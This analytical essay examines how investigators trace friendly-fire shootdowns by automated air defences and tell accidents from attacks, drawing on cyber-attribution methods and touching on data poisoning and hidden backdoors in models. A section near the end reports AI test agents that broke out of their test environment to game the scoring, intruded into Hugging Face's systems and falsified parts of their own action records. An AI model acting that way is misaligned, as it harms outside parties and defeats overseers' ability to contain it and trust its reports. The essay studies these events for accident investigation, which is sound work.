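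The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. Without a data link to battalion headquarters, the crew couldn't see what other units were tracking, and they could reach headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. If an aircraft's Mode 4 failed, the battery had no other electronic way to recognize it.

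Shortly before 23:48 Greenwich time on 22 March, the Tornado began its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, following the published speeds and heights. The descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew saw the symbol for one coming at them. They queried the track by IFF and got no reply. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as its path changed.

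*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, puts the time to decide at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time from the first warning and the time left once the crew had checked the IFF. The crew could at least have tried the radio if they had a minute, but could do little in ten seconds except trust the screen. Whether there was any room for operator error therefore depends on how long they had, and two official sources differ on that by a factor of six.

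The board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them, but its wording suggests it was surer of some than of others. It said a Mode 4 reply "would have prevented" the engagement, and a delay would "probably" have led to a new classification. A better picture of the airspace would have made the crew "more likely" to recognize a friendly aircraft, and the missing Mode 1 codes "increased the probability" of the accident. The Australian definition of a contributing factor requires that the accident would probably not have happened without it, and only the first two of these clearly qualify.

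One of the eight factors, "Autonomous Patriot battery operation", means that the battery was working without its headquarters. The computer did not fire by itself.

### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before it fired again. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that batteries therefore kept their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

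In April 2003, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

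An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation an obvious case of hindsight bias. He doubts the crew ever knew for certain they had hit an F/A-18, and he thinks the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

A battery in automatic mode with its launchers ready would presumably have fired at the false track anyway, so the standby rule did not cause the shootdown. But the rule failed as a safeguard, because it turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. Charles Perrow had warned that safety devices add interactions nobody plans for, and this is a clear example. The case also fits Leveson's theory well, because the director gave a sensible order, the crews obeyed it, and the launcher worked as designed. Engineers can still point to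 the false track, since there would have been nothing to fire at without it.

The Air Force then barred the Patriot units under its operational control from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The units didn't fire again during the war. Hawley notes that this was partly luck, because no more ballistic missiles came, and there is often too little time to ask for permission when one does.

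### What four inquiries concluded

US Central Command investigated the Tornado shootdown at the same time as the British. It concluded that the failure of the Tornado's IFF had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

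The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, studied Patriot's performance throughout the war. It criticized Mode 4, the lack of a shared air picture, and Patriot's largely automatic operation. It also admitted there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

The Army Research Laboratory's study began with a request from General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss and was worried about his crews' "absolute trust in automation". He asked for an explanation of how the Army had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, rather than another account of each operator's actions. Hawley and his colleagues read the inquiries' documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

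The table sorts their conclusions by the four kinds of cause. The first column covers wrong labels from Patriot's software, the nearest equivalent to a model error, since the software was not a learned model.

| Inquiry | Wrong label from the software | Operator error | Integration fault | Organizational cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British board (Tornado) | Missile criteria too broad for Iraq | None: the crew followed the rules | No data link, no Mode 1 codes, failed IFF on the aircraft | Loose rules of engagement, training in generic threats, routes that ignored Patriot positions |
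| US Central Command (Tornado) | Misidentification caused by the IFF failure | None: no negligence | Failed IFF on the aircraft | None named |
| Defense Science Board (both) | Software and displays poorly suited to the war | None named | Unreliable Mode 4, no shared air picture | Largely automatic operation, known IFF problems left unrepaired |
| Hawley (both) | Misclassifications already known from tests | Too much trust in the machine, learned in training | Operators' remaining tasks never properly worked out | Rote training, inexperienced crews, test results that never reached them |

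Some of these placements are debatable. The IFF failure counts here as an integration fault because IFF links an aircraft to a battery, but an engineer could fairly call a dead power supply a broken part. The Tornado's label is also an unusual error, because the computer applied its criteria correctly and still mislabelled the aircraft, so the criteria had to be fixed.

The inquiries differ mostly because they answered different questions. Central Command's published findings dealt with whether the crew had broken the rules, while the Defense Science Board had to decide whether the next version of Patriot could incorporate the lessons of the war. National loyalty explains less of the difference than one might expect. The British board found a fault in a British aircraft, and the harshest judgement on the crews' preparation came from the US Army, whose board considered Patriot "too lethal"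 for crews "trained to such a limited standard". That judgement is compatible with Central Command's findings, because a crew can follow its training, and so not be negligent, even if the training was poor.

Patriot's error rate depends on whether errors are counted per engagement or per chance to make one. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US batteries, nine of ballistic missiles and two of friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board started from about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units. If every flight had passed every unit, there would have been roughly 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and two of them ended in a shootdown. The first figure shows how much a commander should trust a decision to fire, and the second shows that even a very rare failure will occur when so many aircraft are flying.

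An unanswered IFF query was weak evidence that a track was a missile. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to one. Suppose that one friendly aircraft in 20 failed to answer a Mode 4 query and that a missile never answered. A missile would then be 20 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to leave a query unanswered, but the odds would still be 200 to one that the silent track was friendly. The rest of the evidence would have had to come from the flight path, and the criteria for judging it were too weak because an aircraft making an ordinary descent could meet them. The Board was "puzzled" that Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises and no one had permanently fixed it.

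### Was it the software or the training?

The Army also knew before the war that Patriot could confuse aircraft with missiles. Operational tests had exposed the problem, according to Hawley, but upgrades did not fully fix it, and training did not incorporate the test results. Designers assumed that operators would catch the mistakes, and nobody tested whether they could.

Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an older system that the Army built to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. When Patriot entered service in 1984, crews were instructed not to use the mode. They used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, when there were already reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley writes that the Army was so pleased with the results that it came to rely on the mode, and that it later reduced its crews' training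 and experience. This is close to the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found before the Challenger disaster.

Hawley has a personal stake in tracing the shootdowns to ignored warnings. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about using Patriot in automatic mode, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about automation and training, and a later test gives those conclusions some support.

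After the war, the Army rewrote much of Patriot's software to address the problems of 2003 and tested it with a test unit. According to Hawley, friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. This is some evidence that the 2003 shootdowns were not mainly a software fault, but it is not conclusive, because the test unit was badly trained, which Hawley says undermined the test as a measure of the new software. A fair test would have compared trained and untrained crews on both the old and new versions, to show how much training and the new software each helped.

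### What McCarthy's thesis added

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) applied CAST, Leveson's method of accident analysis, to the Tornado shootdown. Many of its recommendations repeat those of the British board, but three of its points go further.

Commanders knew the data link was missing. The equipment was late, and they chose to run the battery without it because the troops nearby needed protection. In such a case, investigators should ask who accepted the risk and whether they considered the danger to friendly aircraft. McCarthy could not tell whether the battalion had.

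He also argues that the missile criteria could be changed, because the battalion could have radioed narrower ones through the neighbouring battery and the crew could have entered them by hand. If he is right, the battalion and the designers were both partly at fault for the broad criteria.

McCarthy's third point is probably the most useful. Controllers normally query aircraft that enter their airspace, and the Tornado had apparently answered no queries all night, but nobody reported this. A radio call could have alerted the crew, who had procedures for flying with a failed IFF, though the British board thought the instructions for this were misleading, so the call might not have been enough. The head of RAF Strike Command had already recommended an IFF check after every take-off. McCarthy proposes repeating it whenever an aircraft passes to a new controller.

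The evidence for the first two points is thin. McCarthy cites only two documents about the accident, the British summary and the Defense Science Board's, and neither describes the decision to run the battery without its link or the option of entering criteria by hand. He concludes that the land and air headquarters coordinated badly despite having liaison officers, but he couldn't establish why. CAST is meant to find such reasons, but doing so requires access to the people involved.

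### Rules that investigators could read

The British board could examine the criteria that the air defence system used to classify the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. It found that they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles in service worldwide, and concluded that they should have been much narrower given the known threat from Iraq. Engineers could then write narrower criteria and work out in advance which descending flight paths would no longer match.

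A learned classifier would have no such list. Investigators might discover, by rerunning it on altered versions of the Tornado's track, that a descent two degrees shallower would have saved the aircraft, but not why. The repair would also be harder to check. Someone would have to retrain the model on more descents by friendly aircraft, then make sure it hadn't become worse at recognizing real missiles.

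The accident still happened, even though the software's rules were readable and tests had shown that it misclassified aircraft. Those rules were less useful to investigators of the F/A-18 shootdown, because the missile track was false from the start. They had to find the interference that caused the false track and the misunderstood order that followed. A learned model would probably not have made either much harder to find.

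### The USS *Gettysburg* in the Red Sea

Just before midnight Greenwich time on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The first jet's crew ejected before a missile destroyed it, and the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The *Gettysburg*'s crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that the carrier's aircraft had attacked that evening.

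U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group of ships, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that sailors did not speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake. All three causes concern people and how the Navy had prepared them.

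The Navy's full investigation, released with heavy redactions, contains much more about equipment than the official summary, which does not mention a software fault. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the IFF had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks. Observers on the *Gettysburg* thought that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system showed the two jets as "unknown". The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on watch did not know their IFF wasn't working. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the ship's combat system.

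The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that crew members up and down the chain of command had relied too much on the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, 2025). They also concluded that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown (Task & Purpose, *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*).

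Only the *Gettysburg*'s captain lost his command, although his crew and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado both had an IFF system that didn't identify a friend and an incomplete picture of the airspace. A reasonable explanation is that the Patriot crew could not have known that the Tornado's IFF was dead, while the *Gettysburg*'s IFF had been failing for weeks on the captain's own ship. The investigators judged that he could have understood and reduced both the equipment faults and his crew's lack of skill. His clearest mistake may therefore have been failing, before that night, to make sure that every watch knew which systems not to trust.

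The investigators also used a stricter standard than the admirals who reviewed the 1988 *Vincennes* shootdown, who judged that ship's captain by what he had seen and heard. They judged the *Gettysburg* captain's decision against "the totality of information available" to him, while accepting that he had lost track of the situation and that his team couldn't help him recover. That standard is fair only if he could have obtained the information in time, which the redactions make hard to check.

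Others also had a duty to act. After a pilot called "Stop shooting at us", the officer running the strike group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up from poor equipment and limited practice. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group whose air defence it was directing.

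Automation contributed to this shootdown because the IFF software was faulty and the crew trusted what the ship's systems showed. The published findings do not mention a learned model.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command's statement that day, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), said that Kuwaiti air defences had "mistakenly shot down" the jets during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that Kuwait had acknowledged this. The cause was still under investigation at the time. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the US Congress's research service also counts the three jets as friendly-fire losses, but its figures don't explain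 the cause.

Who fired is less certain. Three people familiar with early reports told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) repeated the claim but could not confirm it. As The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) pointed out, both aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, so the main puzzle is why the pilot did not identify the F-15Es before firing.

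There is no public evidence that AI played any part in the Kuwait shootdown. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked it to the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over automated weapons. The article mentioned the report about the F/A-18 but considered a Patriot more likely to be responsible, citing a "general consensus" without naming anyone who shared it. It also acknowledged that the public might never learn whether software or people were at fault, which is a good reason not to use the case as a warning about AI.

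Where investigators should start depends on which account is right. If a Patriot battery fired, they should start with the labels its software assigned and its operating mode, as they did in 2003. If a fighter pilot fired three times, they should start with what the pilot saw, what the controllers had told him, and whether his IFF equipment worked.

On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary explanation was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). That could mean a pilot misread a correct display, software mislabelled the F-16, or a data link supplied a wrong track.

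## Telling an accident from an attack: methods from cyber attribution

A wrong track on a data link can come from a software fault or from an enemy. Investigators who never consider an attack may retrain a crew and leave an intruder inside the network. If they blame an enemy too quickly, a defective classifier may stay in service, and their government may retaliate against a country that did nothing.

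Several kinds of attack can look like a model error. Spoofing sends false signals to a sensor, so the model draws a reasonable conclusion from false data. Data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from, so the model learns to make mistakes. In an intrusion, someone gets into the system and changes the model, a database or a setting. Any of the three could make the same false missile appear on the airfield crew's screen.

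Cyber attribution means establishing who carried out and who ordered a hostile computer operation. Herbert Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, gives it two goals: to separate deliberate harm from accidents, and to separate the people who set events in motion from those who only appear to have done so. In one of his examples, a file disappears from an office network, and the records show that a supervisor's computer deleted it. She may have forgotten deleting it, she may be lying, or someone may have tricked or impersonated her, and the log would look the same in each case. Lin adds that people usually start asking who did it only after they have decided there was foul play. Most of the literature is therefore more useful for identifying who was responsible than for telling accidents from attacks, which is what an accident investigator most needs to do.

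### Where the error entered

Investigators can first find where the error entered the system and consider intent later. The table applies three tests to the airfield battery. The "approved copy" is the version of the model that the armed force tested and accepted.

| Test | False signal at the radar | Corrupted training data | Model changed after approval | Ordinary model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
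| Does a different kind of sensor contradict the radar? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does the approved copy make the same mistake on the recorded signals? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does retraining without the suspect data remove the mistake? | No | Yes | Does not apply | No |

The second test is quick if somebody recorded the approved model's hash. A hash is a short signature computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. The third test can be too expensive for a large model. Real cases are also more complicated, since an intruder might change a database and leave the model alone.

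None of these tests shows that anyone meant harm. The false track behind the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 came from electromagnetic interference, not an enemy. A tired contractor can mislabel a batch of training images, and a technician can install an update without logging it.

Evidence of intent mostly comes from outside the model. If false signals appear on many receivers whenever an enemy unit is nearby, and stop when it leaves, spoofing is a more likely cause than a broken antenna. If the training data contains bad examples, investigators can ask who supplied them and whether the errors follow a pattern. Careless labelling tends to scatter errors across many types of aircraft, while a saboteur would probably concentrate them on one important type. After a suspected intrusion, investigators can check whose account made the change and whether that person was at work at the time.

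Inspecting a model can't prove that nobody has sabotaged it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide a fault in it that no practical amount of testing would find. To rule out sabotage, investigators also need to know who trained the model, what data they used, and who has handled it since.

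### From the code to the people behind it

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. Technical analysts ask how an intrusion worked. Operational analysts combine the technical findings with other intelligence to ask what the whole operation looked like and what kind of attacker could have carried it out. At the strategic level, senior analysts and political leaders ask who was responsible, why they did it, and how to respond.

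The answers usually become less certain at the higher levels. Log files may show exactly how an intruder got in, but they seldom show a motive, so analysts need more kinds of evidence at these levels. After intruders broke into the Pentagon, NASA and other American networks in the late 1990s, investigators began with computer records, then used intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead photographs of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, these sources together linked the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

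Their account also shows that a failure can be both an accident and the result of an intrusion. Intruders may not understand the network they have entered and can do damage while only looking around. A small power cut might be a warning, a failed attempt at something much larger, or a spy's mistake. If a spy entered the airfield's network to copy the flight schedule and accidentally corrupted it, the resulting shootdown would have a hostile cause, but nobody would have intended it.

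Rid and Buchanan treat communication as part of attribution because outsiders can test published evidence and add to it. Publication can also provoke the attackers to react. When the security company Kaspersky exposed a Spanish-language spying operation in 2014, the operators dismantled it within an hour. Publicity would not affect a software fault, so a sudden change after an announcement is some evidence of an attacker, though the absence of a change is only weak evidence against one.

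In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Florian Egloff and Max Smeets ask when a state should name an attacker. They observe that governments or companies have attributed much of the significant cyber activity, contrary to what many people assume. But they don't think more public attribution is always better, because it carries risks and its effects depend on the political situation. Among all malicious incidents, the think tank ORF America finds that public attributions are "few and far between". It argues that they need strong evidence and that accusers should be open about how confident they are.

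Secrecy is a bigger problem for accident investigation than for cyber attribution. A government can impose sanctions without publishing its evidence, but engineers need to know how a classifier failed before they can repair it.

### What a clue does to the odds

Suppose 1,000 air-defence failures have occurred in similar conditions, and 50 of them (5%) were attacks. After a new failure, investigators discover that someone logged in to the battery's network from outside that night. Such logins accompany 80% of attacks, or 40 cases. They also accompany 10% of the 950 accidents, or 95 cases, because contractors log in from outside too. An outside login is therefore eight times as likely in an attack as in an accident. But only 40 of the 135 failures with such a login were attacks, so the chance that the new failure was an attack is about 30%.

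The same calculation in odds is:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = (5 / 95) × 8 ≈ 0.42

Odds of 0.42 to 1 are a probability of 0.42 / 1.42, or about 30%. It is easy to misread "eight times likelier under attack" as odds of eight to one that there was an attack, which would be 89%. That would be right only if an attack and an accident had been equally likely before anyone found the login:

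| Chance of attack before the clue | Chance after it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 89% |

Two investigators can therefore agree about every clue and still reach different conclusions, so both should state how likely they thought an attack was before weighing the clues. The 5% here is invented. Nobody has published a count of how many military AI failures turned out to be attacks, and the true share would surely be higher for a battery at war than for one on a training range.

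A second clue of the same strength would raise the 30% to 77%, but only if it were independent of the first. A second report of the same login would add nothing. Lin illustrates independent clues with the sinking of the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in 2010. Investigators from five countries recovered torpedo parts that matched a drawing in North Korean export material. They also found that a few small North Korean submarines had left port two or three days before the sinking and returned two or three days after, while other neighbouring countries' submarines were in or near their bases. The submarine movements alone would prove little, because submarines often go to sea, but they were a separate clue, since a mistake about them could hardly have produced the torpedo parts as well.

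Some clues that help identify an attacker are almost useless for deciding whether there was an attack. For example, Lin suggests asking who would benefit from an intrusion. But when an air-defence battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, the enemy benefits whether or not it played any part in the failure.

### Confidence and competing explanations

American intelligence analysts also state how much confidence they have in a judgement. Under the guidelines Lin quotes, high confidence generally means the information is of high quality or the question allows a solid answer, though the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated.

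Confidence in this sense describes how strong the evidence for a judgement is, not how likely the judgement is to be true. In an American assessment of Iran's nuclear programme, analysts judged "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable material, meaning that they thought it likely but had weak evidence. An investigator might put the chance of an attack at 30% after studying complete logs for months, or after studying a few screenshots for one night. The second estimate is much more likely to change, so a commander should know which one they have been given.

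How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Lin thinks policymakers usually want more confidence before a military strike than before a diplomatic protest, and more before accusing a powerful country than a weak one. If retaliating against an innocent state would be 19 times as harmful as failing to respond to a real attack, retaliation would make sense only if the chance of an attack were above 95%. But disconnecting the battery's network would be worthwhile at 30% if a needless disconnection did less than about 40% of the harm of leaving an intruder inside.

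Analysts also need to compare explanations. In analysis of competing hypotheses, a method developed by the CIA's Richards Heuer, they list every plausible explanation before they favour one, then check each piece of evidence against all of them. They give little weight to evidence that fits every explanation and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. This helps guard against confirmation bias, which probably misled the crew of the *Vincennes*.

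Politics can bias the comparison too. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace a cyberattack to local Shia activists and then assume, without enough evidence, that Iran ordered it. They recommend that senior officials probe for weak assumptions and, if the stakes are high enough, have a separate team repeat the whole analysis. They reject fixed checklists because each case develops differently.

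### The false clues in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, malicious software disrupted the organizers' network. The wireless internet and the official website failed, and some visitors could not print their tickets. Security companies named the program Olympic Destroyer and soon found that it resembled the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian hackers.

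The clue that pointed to North Korea looked especially strong. Programs built with Microsoft's tools often contain a hidden record of the tools used. Kaspersky found that the record in the attack program exactly matched one from a North Korean group's earlier software and matched nothing else in its collection. But its analysts compared the record with the rest of the program and found that the program was built with newer tools than the record listed. Someone had copied the record to frame the North Koreans. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of operations, including this one.

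The possibility of forgery can greatly weaken such a clue. Suppose a group leaves a certain mark in 60% of its operations, and a rival's software contains the same mark by chance 1% of the time. The mark is then 60 times as likely to appear if the group was responsible as if the rival was. If the rival also forges the mark in one operation out of five, the mark will appear in about 21% of the rival's operations, and the ratio falls to less than three to one.

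Rid and Buchanan warned in 2014 that attackers can easily fake language settings and working hours. Evidence of rare knowledge or equipment is harder to fake. The makers of Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, needed detailed information about the plant and probably centrifuges of the same type for testing, which ruled out most suspects.

This last kind of reasoning can mislead an accident investigator, because ordinary failures also happen at weak points. A false track that falls exactly within a classifier's blind spot may look like the work of someone who knew about the blind spot, but the match is evidence of an attack only if an attacker would hit that point more often than normal traffic does.

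### Machine, person and responsible party

Clark and Landau argued in *Untangling Attribution* that "the attribution problem" is several problems. Lin uses an invented case to separate three of them. An attack on a Pentagon computer in San Francisco comes from the computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece, has taken control of her computer. He belongs to a Russian criminal gang whose leader is friends with a Russian intelligence officer. The officer recently complained to the gang leader about the San Francisco site, though neither of them mentioned hacking.

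Which answer matters depends on the purpose. To stop the damage, the Pentagon's technicians need to block the machine in Arkansas. Prosecutors need to identify George. A government that wants to prevent the next attack needs to know who was ultimately behind this one. Computer evidence alone cannot establish whether that was the gang, Russia, China or Greece, because that depends partly on what "responsible" means.

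An accident investigator can use similar levels:

| Lin's level | Nearest equivalent in a misfire | Question for the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | AI model or other component | What produced the harmful output or action? |
| Person at the keyboard | Operator | Who accepted it or set it in motion? |
| Ultimately responsible party | Organization | Who chose, allowed or ordered the conditions? |

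The comparison helps people avoid treating an answer at one level as an answer at every level. Finding that a classifier gave the wrong label doesn't settle whether the officer should have noticed the error, just as tracing an attack to a computer in Arkansas doesn't identify the person who used it.

It breaks down in several places. George wanted to do harm and the officer did not, so following the chain upwards from the officer doesn't lead to a plan. The table also has no place for an integration fault. Attribution normally ends when analysts find the responsible party, but an accident may have several necessary causes in unrelated organizations.

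Proof of an attack would not complete an accident inquiry. If an enemy changed the airfield's flight schedule through an account that should have been closed a year earlier, both the enemy's action and the open account were necessary for the shootdown, so investigators would still have to find out why nobody had closed the account.

Lin adapts a scale by cyber-policy researcher Jason Healey that describes how far a state is involved in hacking. The state may prohibit hacking but fail to stop it, tolerate it, encourage it, direct it, or do it itself. A headquarters can be involved in a dangerous shortcut to similar degrees. It might have banned approving targets unread, ignored the practice, praised the crews who worked fastest, or set a quota that crews could meet only that way. These are all organizational causes, but they call for different remedies.

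### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered part of its systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole operation. The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and worked out what the agents had done, but didn't know which model they ran on. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open model. It had reported the incident to law enforcement.

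On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified the agents as its own models. It had been testing their hacking ability and had deliberately left off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The models had broken out of the test environment to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The possibilities that Hugging Face had published did not include a company's own test going wrong, and comparing hypotheses can't identify the right one if it isn't on the list.

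OpenAI, where the attack originated, identified the source itself. In its later technical report, OpenAI wrote that it noticed suspicious activity on its network on 19 July. It contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, and on 20 July concluded that the two events were probably connected. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which cites Reuters. If OpenAI had not made the connection, the police would have had good reason to keep looking for a criminal.

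Lin's three levels fit this case badly. Investigators could identify the machines, but no person was typing the commands. OpenAI was responsible for running the test, but it had not ordered the break-in. The same event was an attack on Hugging Face and a misfire for OpenAI. Lin notes that some computer behaviour is so likely to be deliberate that investigators presume malice. That presumption was reasonable when only people could carry out thousands of purposeful steps on someone else's network, but investigators now also have to ask whether any person wanted the result.

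OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* through METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They focused on the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation from 7 to 13 July. They did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs or earlier incidents in training.

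According to OpenAI's technical report, staff investigated an alert on 27 June and decided that they didn't need to stop the test. After a more serious alert on 5 July, they took the affected service offline and added restrictions, but testing resumed on 7 July. The company acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also said that its product safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but detection alone might not have prevented the break-in, because staff had already detected related activity and let the test continue.

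Separating the two subjects made each easier to study, since Wijk and colleagues at METR could examine the agents' motives without having to judge OpenAI's staff. OpenAI had first said, in July, that the models were after the test's solutions, but the METR researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The researchers had an advantage over most cyber investigators because they could read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records examined, so even these needed checking against other evidence.

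However, the agents' actions and the company's are not entirely separate causes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes evidence from OpenAI's investigation that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their surroundings when their normal tools failed. If that training made the break-in more likely, the agents' behaviour also had an organizational cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

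### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within days of one another. Many people suspected an attack. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or caused by hostile actors. The problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions.

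A cluster like this is weaker evidence of a common attacker than it seems, because people notice a bad week and forget the ordinary ones. Suppose major outages happen independently, at an average of one a week. The chance of five or more in any particular week is under 0.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%.

Outages can also have a common cause without an attacker. AI tools are finding many new security flaws, and organizations are hurrying to patch them, but rushed patches can also cause failures. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thought that the outages probably weren't connected but that the weaknesses they revealed might be. If rushed patching did contribute, investigators who looked only for an intruder would have missed a cause that organizations could fix.

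How reassuring the government's statement was depends on how thoroughly officials had looked for an attack. Suppose an outage had a 5% chance of being an attack, and investigators would find traces of a real attack within a week half the time. A week without traces would lower the chance to about 2.6%. If they would find traces on the first day only a tenth of the time, a day without any would hardly change the original 5%. An official who reports no evidence of an attack should therefore explain what investigators have examined. A real cyberattack hit an unclassified CIA system the same month, so officials had to judge each incident on its own evidence.

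### Why a wrong answer can escalate

In February 1898 an explosion sank the American battleship *Maine* in Havana harbour, which Spain controlled, and killed about 260 men. A naval inquiry concluded in March that a mine had caused the explosion, but did not say who had laid it. Many Americans blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. In 1976 a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the explosion had probably started inside the ship, perhaps with a fire in a coal bunker. The United States had other reasons for war, but the belief that Spain had attacked the ship made peace much harder to keep.

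Investigators can also identify the right country but wrongly conclude that its government ordered the attack. In a talk covered in The CyberWire's *Attribution*, Rid used the 1914 assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to warn against haste. Officials in Vienna quickly blamed Serbia, although the assassin's connection to the Serbian state was far from clear, and the accusation helped start the First World War.

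Lin writes that good attribution can take weeks or months, and that early judgements are generally less reliable than later ones. But a state that retaliates long after an attack has a weaker claim to self-defence, and its leaders may feel that silence makes them look weak, so they may act on evidence they would reject if they had more time. Dismissing a real attack as a malfunction is also dangerous, because it leaves the state open to another.

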